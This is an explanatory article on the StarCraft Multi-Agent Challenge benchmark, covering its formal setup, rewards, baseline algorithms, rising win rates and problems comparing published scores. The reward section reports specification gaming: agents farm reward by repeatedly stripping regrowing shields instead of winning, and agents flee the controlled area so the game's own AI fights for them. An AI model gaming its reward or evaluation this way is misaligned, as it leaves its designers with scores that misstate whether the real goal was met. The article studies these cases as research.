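# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) as a benchmark for cooperative AI

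## What is SMAC, and what kind of cooperation does it test?

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its tasks are small battles in Blizzard's real-time strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the other side. Each learning agent sees only its unit's surroundings and receives the same reward as its teammates. The usual score is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the learning team destroys the enemy within a time limit.

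### Origins

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, introduced SMAC in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) because research on cooperative teams of agents had no common test. Researchers who trained single agents could already compare their algorithms on Atari games or on simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo. Most papers on cooperative teams used a one-off toy problem, sometimes one that suited the algorithm the paper proposed, which made it hard to tell whether a new algorithm improved on an old one. In an older testbed, Keepaway soccer, a team tries to keep the ball inside a fixed area, but Samvelyan and colleagues thought that most of the players needed little coordination.

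AI researchers had already studied StarCraft, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had just reached an impressive level in the full game, using one central controller to give orders to every unit. The full game combines macromanagement (resources, buildings, the economy) with micromanagement, the fine control of units in a fight. SMAC keeps only the micromanagement and divides it among the units. Its designers did not intend it as training for full games. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), several of them listed the features they thought made it demanding: a limited view for each agent, teams of up to 27, up to 70 available actions, and long sequences of actions before a victory.

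### The formal problem

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) covers many kinds of games, including competitive ones. SMAC is fully cooperative, and the standard model for fully cooperative games is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a Dec-POMDP, each member of a team gets its own partial observation of the world's true state. All members act at the same time, their combined action determines the probability of each possible next state, and the team receives a single numerical reward.

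A Dec-POMDP is a tuple G = ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩. S is the set of states, and U is the set of actions available to each of the n agents. P(s′ | s, **u**) is the probability that state s and joint action **u** lead to state s′, and r(s, **u**) is the team's reward. Z is the set of possible observations, and O(s, a) gives the observation that agent a receives in state s. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. Each agent a follows a policy πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), which gives the probability of each action uᵃ after the agent's own history τᵃ of observations and actions. The goal of training is to find policies that maximize the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Samvelyan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in all their experiments, so a reward 100 time steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

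The problem is cooperative because all agents share a single reward function, r, which has no agent index. If each agent had its own reward function, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, in which agents can have different goals.

Controlling the team as a single agent that picks a joint action scales poorly, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units. Five Marines with 11 possible actions each have 11⁵ = 161,051 joint actions at every step. A central controller would also break the rule that each unit acts on its own view. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training in simulation, the algorithm may use the true state and the histories of all agents. After training, each agent's policy depends only on its own history. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden,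 Wang and colleagues, 2026) still calls CTDE the dominant paradigm in MARL.

Centralised training can link teammates closely. In the 2019 experiments, all agents on a team shared one neural network and its parameters, and only an identity label in the input distinguished them. The agents learned together throughout training but made their decisions separately.

### One battle, step by step

A SMAC scenario is one fixed battle, with given armies and terrain. In the scenario 5m_vs_6m, for example, the learning team has five Marines, infantry that shoot from a distance, and the enemy has six. The game AI controls the enemy using hand-written heuristics that do not change with experience, and it orders its units to attack at the start.

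At each time step, an agent observes only the area within a circle of radius 9 around its unit. For every living unit inside the circle, friend or enemy, it receives the distance, relative x and y position, health, shield and unit type. It also observes its own health, shield and type. The benchmark can add the last actions of visible teammates, and the height and walkability of the terrain at eight points around the unit, but the 2019 experiments left both out. An agent cannot distinguish a teammate outside the circle from a dead one.

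During training, the algorithm can also read the global state, which contains the features of every unit on the field, its position relative to the centre of the map, and each agent's last action. The state also includes one item that no agent observes, the cooldown of each allied unit, which is the time it must wait before attacking again.

The agent then chooses to move north, south, east or west, to stop, or to attack a specific enemy. Medivacs heal a chosen teammate instead of attacking. A dead agent can only take the empty action, "no-op". Agents can attack only enemies within a radius of 6. Without that limit, an agent could order an attack on a distant enemy and the game would move the unit there automatically. Agents can see further than they can shoot, so they have to learn to approach first. SMAC sets its own sight and shooting ranges, which can differ from those in the normal game.

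The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learning team. *Shapley Machine* (2025), a later paper, sets the limit at 70 time steps in the 5m_vs_6m scenario and 250 in 3s_vs_5z.

SMAC also changes how the agents' units behave. In normal StarCraft II, an idle unit under attack shoots back without an order, so an agent that had learned nothing would still fight, and any victory would be partly due to Blizzard's programming. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore built copies of the units that neither pick targets nor respond to attacks on their own. Enemy units keep their automatic responses. The instructions for adding scenarios in *SMAC*, the code repository of Whiteson's laboratory, WhiRL, also call for the modified copies.

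### Scenarios and tactics

Two tactics from ordinary StarCraft play are important in the 14 scenarios of the 2019 paper. The first is focus fire, in which the whole team shoots at one enemy until it dies, then turns to the next. A wounded Marine shoots as hard as a healthy one, so damage spread over six enemies leaves all six firing, while the same damage concentrated on a few kills some of them. Focus fire can lead to overkill, which means inflicting more damage than a kill requires. If one more shot will kill an enemy and five Marines all fire at it, four shots are wasted. Avoiding overkill is harder than focusing fire for agents that act simultaneously and cannot confer, because they must agree on a target and also on who should not shoot it. The second tactic, kiting, suits units that shoot from a distance against enemies that must come close to attack. The shooters retreat while the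 enemy chases them, and fire whenever the gap allows.

In symmetric scenarios, both sides have the same army. In 3s5z, for example, each side has three Stalkers, which attack from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. Zealots are especially effective against Stalkers, and the agents have to discover this and protect their own Stalkers.

Asymmetric scenarios, such as 5m_vs_6m, give the enemy a larger army, so the agents need to pay close attention to each enemy's health when choosing a target. For comparison, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote a simple heuristic in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies, then attacks the next nearest. It won 42% of its battles in 3s5z but 0% in 5m_vs_6m, so this crude form of focus fire was not enough to overcome even one extra Marine.

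The remaining scenarios each require a special tactic, which the designers call a "micro-trick". In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers face five Zealots. The designers think the Stalkers can win only by kiting the Zealots around the map and killing them one at a time. In corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, small units that are weak alone but deadly when they surround a target. The designers expected the Zealots to block a narrow passage, where the Zerglings' numbers matter less.

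Agents do not always win in the expected way. In corridor, agents trained with MA-Trace, an algorithm from *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), learned an alternative to blocking the passage. One or two Zealots draw most of the Zerglings to the far side of the arena and die there, while the stronger group hides in a corner. That group then attacks the waiting Zerglings from behind and kills them one by one. A scenario's label describes the tactic its designers had in mind, and the win rate counts all wins equally, so one has to watch replays to learn which tactic a winning team used.

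### What the agents get rewarded for

The goal is to win, but by default agents also receive reward during the battle. At each time step the team gets one point for every point of damage it deals, 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 points for winning the battle. The environment then scales the total so that the maximum for a battle is about 20. There is no direct penalty for losing one's own units.

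A Marine in the standard game has 45 hit points, so the maximum raw reward in 5m_vs_6m is 530, made up of 6 × 45 = 270 for damage, 6 × 10 = 60 for kills and 200 for the win. After scaling, each raw point becomes 20/530 ≈ 0.038.

| Event in 5m_vs_6m | Raw points | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Kill bonus for one Marine | 10 | 0.38 |
| One Marine destroyed from full health (damage and bonus) | 55 | 2.08 |
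| Win bonus | 200 | 7.55 |
| Five Marines destroyed, then defeat | 275 | 10.38 |
| Six Marines destroyed, victory | 530 | 20.00 |

A team that kills five of the six Marines can lose the battle and still earn more than half the maximum reward. The kill bonus only weakly encourages focus fire. A team that reduced all six Marines to one hit point each without killing any would get 264 raw points, almost as many as the team with five kills. Agents have to learn for themselves that dead enemies stop shooting and that surviving longer lets them do more damage.

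SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no other rewards. A losing team with five kills gets the same −1 as a team that never fired. The sparse reward matches the goal of winning exactly, but an untrained team that loses every battle can't learn from it which attempts came close. The MA-Trace paper considers learning from win or loss alone prohibitively hard in most scenarios.

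The denser reward can reward agents for prolonging a battle instead of winning it, as in 3s_vs_5z. Stalkers and Zealots have shields, which absorb damage before health does and slowly grow back if the unit is left alone. Damaging a shield earns reward, so a team can strip a Zealot's shield, wait for it to recover and strip it again. Removing 200 points of regrown shield earns as much reward as winning. In the MA-Trace experiments, the agents soon won almost every battle in this scenario, but with further training their average reward climbed quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

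Samvelyan had seen the same behaviour, and describes it in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. The policies spared Protoss enemies (the faction that includes Stalkers and Zealots) they could have killed, let the shields recover and attacked again. Dharna and colleagues write that a patch closed the loophole, but the 2021 results show that it was still open in the version used for MA-Trace. It matters which quantity a SMAC learning curve plots, because a rising reward can go with fewer wins in a scenario with shields.

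Rewarding only the final result also led to unexpected behaviour. Foerster recalls in the same collection that in early experiments without the intermediate rewards, scores rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning program controlled them. StarCraft II's own AI then took over the units and fought competently, which was the same problem as automatic return fire but with a whole army. Samvelyan and colleagues changed the handling of the boundary to stop this.

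### One reward for the whole team

Samvelyan and colleagues gave two reasons for studying teams with a single reward. The first was practical: many systems with multiple parts have one operator who can state the overall goal, such as less traffic congestion. The second was that results are easier to compare. In a game where interests conflict, an agent's result depends on its opponents, so researchers would have to agree on a set of opponents before comparing anything. With one team reward and a fixed scripted enemy, they can directly compare a win rate of 80% in 5m_vs_6m with another method's win rate in the same scenario.

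Because the agents share a reward, a Marine that hides at the back while its teammates win gets the same reward they do. The learning algorithm therefore has to work out whose actions earned the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and much of the work on SMAC addresses it. For instance, QMIX, an algorithm from Whiteson's group, learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team.

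SMAC leaves out some of the difficulties people usually mean when they say cooperation is hard. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) sets out a much wider research agenda, which groups the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings: understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities; communicating with them despite mistrust and deception; making commitments that hold when someone has an incentive to renege; and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. A Marine in SMAC has no motive to deceive a teammate or break an agreement, because it cannot gain anything that the teammate does not gain too. Such a team does not need commitments or institutions, and most of what remains is the problem of coordinating with partial information. That problem is hard and worth solving, but a perfect SMAC score would not show whether the same agents could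 keep an agreement.

Agents that share a goal may still have to work with unfamiliar partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), recent advances on this problem came mainly in the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Standard SMAC does not test ad hoc teamwork, because it tests agents with the same teammates they trained with.

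Researchers can adapt SMAC's scenarios to test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) used four of them, including 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. At the start of each battle, they filled some places in the team with agents their algorithm controlled and the rest with agents from teams they had trained separately, using five standard algorithms including QMIX. They compare this to a warehouse where robots from two companies must lift a box together. When they mixed the separately trained teams, they found that even two teams trained with the same algorithm had learned incompatible conventions, so an agent that is skilled at a scenario may not be able to play it with equally skilled strangers.

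Wang and colleagues also built POAM, an algorithm for the mixed teams whose agents use their own observations to keep a running summary of their teammates' behaviour. These agents scored higher than the same kind of agent without the summary, most clearly in 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z. Both kinds still scored lower with teammates from new training runs than with those they had trained with.

A few papers have built on this work. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) and *Shapley Machine* test further algorithms on the same scenarios. McAlinden and colleagues asked whether the part of the algorithm that estimates the team's prospects during training should also receive the outside teammates' observations and actions. Including this information worked as well as or better than leaving it out. They traced the benefit to less noisy estimates, because the algorithm can separate the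 effect of its own agents' actions from the luck of drawing good or bad partners.

Every unit in these mixed teams still receives the same reward, so even unfamiliar partners share the agent's goal. Wang and colleagues point to a different suite, Melting Pot, for cases where unfamiliar partners' goals may conflict with the agent's own.

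## How did SMAC become the standard test, and how fast did scores rise?

Samvelyan and his co-designers released SMAC with PyMARL, a code framework that included working versions of the algorithms new methods would have to beat. Within about a year SMAC was the most used test in its field. Scores rose almost as quickly. In 2019 the best algorithm won at most 3% of its battles in three of the 14 scenarios. By 2021 researchers had reached win rates of at least 80% in all the popular scenarios.

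### PyMARL and the spread of SMAC

PyMARL is built on PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Samvelyan and colleagues divided it into modules so that a researcher can replace one part of an algorithm and keep the rest. The modules share recorded battles through a common data structure, and the code processes the battles in large batches to save time. The framework came with five algorithms: IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and QTRAN.

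A researcher with a new idea could therefore download the test, the rival methods and the training code together. The designers also published data from their own training runs, which saved others a lot of computing. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card of the time, and they recommended five runs per scenario, so testing one algorithm on all 14 scenarios would take 560 to 1,120 hours on a single card.

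*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. SMAC appeared in 37 of them, more than any other environment, although it did not exist for the first three years of that period. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a set of simple two-dimensional tasks from 2017, came second with 33 papers, and no other environment appeared in more than nine. The Particle Environment was still ahead of SMAC in 2019, but SMAC has dominated since 2020. The survey gives the open-source baselines as one reason.

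PyMARL's algorithms are also common in the survey. QMIX appears in 35 papers, VDN in 23, COMA in 22 and IQL in 20, making them four of the five most used. Almost three quarters of the survey's 150 algorithms appear in only one paper. PyMARL made these four easy to run, but they are all older than SMAC, so PyMARL isn't the only reason for their wide use.

SMAC had over 600 citations on Google Scholar by 2023, according to a revision that year of *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a successor benchmark. Researchers still use the original. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), on learning from recorded battles, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both call SMAC a standard testbed.

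Recent papers often combine SMAC with a newer variant. *QSIM* (2026) and *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) report results on both SMAC and SMACv2, while *MARPO* (2025) adds SMAC-Hard, which has more varied opponents. *MA-JEPA* (2026), whose agents learn a predictive model of the game, covers eight of the original scenarios. It allows only 100,000 training steps on the easy scenario 2s_vs_1sc, so learning speed matters there as well as the final score. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses SMAX, a re-creation of SMAC's battles that needs less computation because it doesn't run the StarCraft II engine.

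### How the baseline algorithms work

IQL, VDN and QMIX all learn action values. An action value, written Q, is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if an agent takes a certain action now and the best available actions afterwards. An agent with good estimates can pick the action with the highest value.

In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns its own values, Q_a, from its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are also learning and trying things out. A Marine may attack the same enemy in the same situation twice and win only once, because a teammate happened to help that time. The Marine can't tell whether the difference came from chance or from a teammate trying something new, and its learning may never settle.

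Value decomposition networks (VDN) train the agents' values together. The algorithm adds them up to get a value for the team:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_n

Training adjusts this sum to fit the team's reward. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with its own highest value, which also maximizes the sum. But an agent's action adds the same amount to the sum whatever the others choose at that moment. If four shots are enough to kill an enemy, VDN still has to give a simultaneous fifth shot the same value as the first.

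QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which can combine the values in more complicated ways. A second network sets the mixing network's weights according to the global state, so the combination can change during a battle. The agents need neither network after training. QMIX imposes one condition on the mixture, the monotonicity constraint:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

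In words, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. The algorithm enforces this by making all the mixing weights non-negative.

The constraint lets agents choose their actions separately. If one agent in any joint action switches to the action with its highest Q_a, Q_tot cannot fall. After every agent has switched in turn, Q_tot is at least as high as it was at the start. Since this holds for any starting joint action, the agents' highest-Q_a actions together maximize Q_tot. Five Marines with 11 actions each therefore need to compare only 11 values apiece, instead of searching 161,051 joint actions.

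The price is that QMIX cannot represent some situations. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, print a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive a joint payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 12 | −12 | −12 |
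| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 12, when both agents play A. Agent 1 does better with A than with B if agent 2 plays A, but better with B if agent 2 plays B. A correct monotonic mixture would therefore need both Q₁(A) > Q₁(B) and Q₁(A) < Q₁(B), which is impossible. In the example that Hu and colleagues give, QMIX learns a table with −12 in place of 12 in the top left corner and the other entries correct, so the agents get 0.

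Overkill has a similar structure. QMIX can represent a fifth shot that adds nothing, but not a situation where all the Marines act at once and one of them should shoot if its teammates hold fire and move away if they shoot.

PyMARL's other two algorithms avoid this restriction. COMA trains a central network to estimate the value of joint actions. It uses this network to estimate how much each agent's action contributed, by comparing that action with the others the agent could have taken. The agents' policies then shift towards the actions that helped. QTRAN learns an unrestricted team value alongside a VDN-style sum, and tries to make the same joint action score highest on both. Doing this exactly would take too much computation, so QTRAN approximates it. In the designers' tests on three of the easiest scenarios, QTRAN did poorly in 3s5z and learned far more slowly than VDN and QMIX in 2s3z.

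### The first results

For the 2019 results, Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and had the agents fight 32 test battles. The table gives the best median win rate, in per cent, from the last 250,000 steps of training. The script is the designers' nearest-enemy heuristic. We calculated the last row.

| Scenario | Group | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
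| 2s_vs_1sc | Easy | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2s3z | Easy | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3s5z | Easy | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1c3s5z | Easy | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 10m_vs_11m | Easy | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Hard | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | Hard | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | Hard | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | Hard | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
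| 6h_vs_8z | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| MMM2 | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| corridor | Super hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

QMIX did best overall, and its lead over VDN came mostly from a few scenarios. In MMM2, where both sides mix Marines, Marauders (tougher infantry) and a Medivac, QMIX won 69% of its battles and VDN 1%. In 3s5z, QMIX won 97% and IQL 10%, while VDN also did well. COMA's average was slightly below that of the script, which had the advantage of seeing the whole battlefield.

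The designers labeled the scenarios easy, hard or super hard based on these results, so the labels reflect what was difficult for the algorithms of 2019. They suspected that exploration was the bottleneck in many of the super-hard scenarios, because a team that almost never finds a winning tactic has little to learn from.

A recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, was crucial for QMIX in 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers have to keep kiting for at least 100 time steps. QMIX did not need one in 3s5z.

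Two lessons that seemed to follow from the table soon turned out to be wrong as general rules. In the table, agents that learned independently did much worse than agents trained through a shared team value. COMA, which is on-policy (it learns only from battles its current policies have fought), did worse than the three algorithms that reuse old battles.

### Independent learning catches up

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO (IPPO), an on-policy algorithm. IPPO gives each agent its own version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training single agents. Whiteson, whose group had developed QMIX, was a co-author.

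PPO trains a policy and a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than predicted, PPO makes it more likely in future. The difference from the prediction is called the advantage, A. PPO limits the size of each change by maximizing the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose an agent took an action that had a probability of 0.30, and it went well. The update gains nothing further by raising that probability above 0.36.

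IPPO's value function uses only the agent's own observations, and no network estimates how well the whole team will do. After 10 million training steps, IPPO had a median win rate of 80% in corridor, 60% in 6h_vs_8z and 90% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the three scenarios in which no 2019 algorithm got above 3%. In the paper's own comparison, it also clearly beat QMIX in all three.

Clipping was essential to this. When the researchers removed it from both the policy and the value function, the algorithm did poorly in all six scenarios they tried. Clipping the value function as well as the policy helped in some, including corridor and MMM2. To test whether clipping helps only by slowing learning, they gave the unclipped version a lower learning rate, but this did not close the gap. They tentatively suggest that clipping blocks the most damaging updates, so each agent's teammates change less abruptly,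 which eases the main difficulty of independent learning.

They also drew a conclusion about SMAC itself. Independent learners are prone to a coordination failure called relative overgeneralisation, in which agents avoid the best joint action because they are penalised if only some of them attempt it. In the payoff table above, if agent 2 plays A with probability p, agent 1 can expect 12p − 12(1 − p) = 24p − 12 from A and −12p from B or C. A is the better choice only if p is above one third. An agent whose partner rarely tries A learns to avoid it too, and then neither discovers the payoff of 12.

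Schroeder de Witt and colleagues confirmed that IPPO falls into this trap in a small game designed to contain it. Because IPPO did well in hard SMAC scenarios, they inferred that the trap seems to be absent there. They suggest this may be because a battle lasts many steps, so agents can replace one difficult simultaneous decision with a series of easier ones. For example, a Marine that opens fire early still does damage, and its teammates can join a step later. The inference is reasonable for corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but weaker for 6h_vs_8z, where IPPO lost 40% of its battles.

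### MAPPO and the information it was missing

The 2020 paper also compared IPPO with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose value function takes the global state as input. The researchers took MAPPO's results from an anonymous preprint, which reported win rates of 0% in corridor, about 9% in 6h_vs_8z and 80% in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Oddly, IPPO did substantially worse in several hard scenarios when the researchers gave its own value function the full state during training.

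*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) offers a likely explanation. SMAC's global state covers every unit, but it leaves out some of what an agent's own observation contains: which agent it is, which moves and attacks it can make, and how far it is from the other units. A value function that reads only this state gets the same input for every agent, so it must predict the same reward for a Zealot in the middle of the fight as for one standing apart. In the paper's tests, MAPPO did worse in the harder scenarios with this input, but did well when the global state was combined with the agent's own observation. The same problem probably held MAPPO back in the 2020 comparison, though this is an inference from the two papers.

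Dead agents caused another problem, because their inputs differ from those of living agents and the value function predicts poorly for them. They account for about 20% of the time steps in most scenarios. Yu and colleagues replaced a dead agent's input with zeros and its identity label, which improved results considerably. They also reused each batch of battles fewer times than is usual with single agents, and recommended keeping ε below 0.2.

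The next table shows median win rates, in per cent, on the five super-hard scenarios from 2019 to 2021. A dash means the 2020 paper's table has no figure.

| Scenario | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 1 | 80 | 84 | 98 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
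| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | – | 39 | 70 | 94 |
| MMM2 | 69 | – | 88 | 87 | 91 |

MAPPO's win rate was at least 84% in all 23 scenarios that Yu and colleagues tested, and about 97% or more in 18 of them. But not every run succeeded, and in 3s5z_vs_3s6z the standard deviation of the win rate across six runs was 34 percentage points.

QMIX also improved, from 1% to 84% on the corridor map, with the same basic algorithm. Yu and colleagues had retuned it and trained it for up to 10 million steps, compared with the usual 2 million in the survey by Gorsane and colleagues. So part of the rise in SMAC scores came from longer training and better settings rather than new algorithms.

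IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same in most scenarios. The main exception was 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team. This supports the 2020 finding that agents can do well in SMAC without a centralised value function. The results were different in the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The two algorithms scored about the same with two players, but with five players MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

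"Independent" is also only partly accurate, because the agents in both papers, as in 2019, shared their network parameters, so each learned from the experience of all. When Yu and colleagues gave every MAPPO agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 91% to 13% in MMM2 and from 88% to 11% in 6h_vs_8z. They did not report the same test for IPPO, but sharing parameters clearly contributed a great deal to MAPPO's results.

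### The ceiling

Gorsane and colleagues traced the highest published win rate for each of the 14 most popular scenarios, year by year. By 2021 most of these rates were at or near 100%, and only a few were still around 80–90%. QMIX had also caught up. Hu and colleagues tuned it separately for each of 15 scenarios and reached a win rate of at least 90% in all of them. SMAC's designers had hoped it would be a standard benchmark for years to come, but researchers solved most of it in about two years.

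Ellis and colleagues warned that with scores this high, better algorithms might no longer score higher on SMAC. A test usually consists of 32 battles, so each battle is worth 3.1 percentage points. Several of MAPPO's scores are 96.9%, or 31 wins out of 32, so an algorithm that won every battle would gain only one more win.

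## Can published SMAC scores be compared?

Readers can usually compare two SMAC scores from the same paper, provided the researchers tuned both algorithms with equal care. Comparing scores across papers is much riskier. Research groups have used different scenarios, training lengths, settings and versions of StarCraft II, and many left out the details a reader would need to correct for these differences.

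### The 2019 rules

Samvelyan and colleagues published evaluation rules with the benchmark. Under these rules, researchers should not change what agents can observe or do, the map files, the difficulty of the game AI or the time limits. They must keep execution decentralised and are encouraged to use the default reward.

In their own experiments, the designers ran 32 test battles every 10,000 steps with random exploration switched off. They plotted the median of five runs with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They gave the number of runs and training steps, and suggested that researchers also report the hardware and time they used.

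The designers chose the median so that one unusual run would not distort the result, but the median can also hide failures. Five runs with win rates of 0, 0, 95, 97 and 100% have a median of 95%. The 25th percentile, here 0%, shows the two failed runs, so a median is much less informative without the range. The results table in the 2019 paper gives only medians.

A test of 32 battles is also noisy. If a team's true win rate is 90% and the battles are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 32), or about 5.3 percentage points. The 2019 table reports the highest median from the last 250,000 steps, which is the best of 25 tests, so chance tends to inflate it. Researchers who average their final tests will tend to get a lower score from the same training runs.

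The rules did not set a training length, a limit on tuning, a game version or the scenarios a paper must include. The 2019 paper used 14 scenarios, but the repository held more, and the list had already changed since an early test release. The training settings had changed too. QMIX updated its networks once every eight battles in the early release and after every battle in the 2019 paper.

### Missing details

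Gorsane and colleagues surveyed 75 papers on cooperative MARL, including work on SMAC, and checked what researchers had reported. Of these papers, 26 included no measure of spread, such as a standard deviation or a percentile range. Twenty-two omitted the number of training runs, and 49 omitted the number of test battles or episodes. Only one paper included a statistical test, and 39 had no public code.

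About 40% of the 2021 papers also had no ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see how much each contributes. Without one, a higher score could come from the new idea or from some other change in the code. However, ablations had become much more common since the field's early years.

Gorsane and colleagues collected QMIX's published win rates in MMM2 and found that game version and training length explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on every reported detail, including these two. The remaining differences must come from something the papers left out, so readers can't identify the cause.

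### Choosing the scenarios

Gorsane and colleagues report that SMAC has 23 scenarios, but they found 39 in use because researchers had added their own. Half of the 39 appeared in only one or two papers. Most researchers tested on a small selection, which they could have chosen after seeing the results.

Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 experiments to find out how much the selection matters, using the data Samvelyan and colleagues had released from every run. They compared algorithms by the probability that one scores higher than another, the share of runs that reach each score, and sample efficiency (how quickly scores rise with training). On all 14 scenarios, QMIX beat VDN, the simpler method that adds up the agents' values, in both final performance and sample efficiency.

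They then repeated the analysis with six scenarios, a typical number for a paper: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, 3s_vs_5z and bane_vs_bane. The difference in performance disappeared, and VDN now looked more sample efficient.

In 2019, QMIX had an average win rate of 65% over all 14 scenarios, compared with 53% for VDN, but over these six QMIX averaged 58% and VDN 59%. Almost all of QMIX's lead came from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, none of which is among the six. Yet the selection looks reasonable, because it covers a range of difficulty and includes two scenarios that no algorithm could solve in 2019.

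A researcher could accidentally leave out all three of the scenarios that favoured QMIX, since 462 of the 3,003 ways to choose six scenarios from 14 (about 15%) exclude them. A researcher who tries several selections and publishes the most flattering one is much more likely to leave them out.

### Tuning the algorithms

Hu and colleagues showed that settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. They kept QMIX's basic method and changed the details of its training, which researchers often treat as minor:

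- The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the network. Replacing the usual one, RMSProp, with another called Adam raised the win rate in corridor by 100 percentage points when several copies of the game ran in parallel.
- The exploration schedule sets how often agents act at random. Agents start with only random actions and gradually reduce them to 5%. Stretching this period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 points in 6h_vs_8z and 23 points in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. After 100,000 steps, agents on the longer schedule still choose 81% of their actions at random. A period of a million steps made training collapse.
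- Widening the network's layers from 64 to 256 units added 18 points in 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

The number of games run in parallel can change the score, even when researchers choose it for convenience. Running more games at once saves time, but it also reduces the rounds of learning if the total number of samples is fixed. That total is S = E × P × I, where E is the number of samples per battle, P the number of parallel games and I the number of rounds of learning, so doubling P halves I. Hu and colleagues found that QMIX did better with fewer parallel games, though training took longer and was less stable.

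The next table shows their median win rates for QMIX, in per cent. For the third column, they tuned QMIX separately in each scenario. For the last column, they looked for one general set of settings, and the only exception they list is a longer exploration period in 6h_vs_8z.

| Scenario | Before tuning | Tuned per scenario | General settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
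| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 84 |
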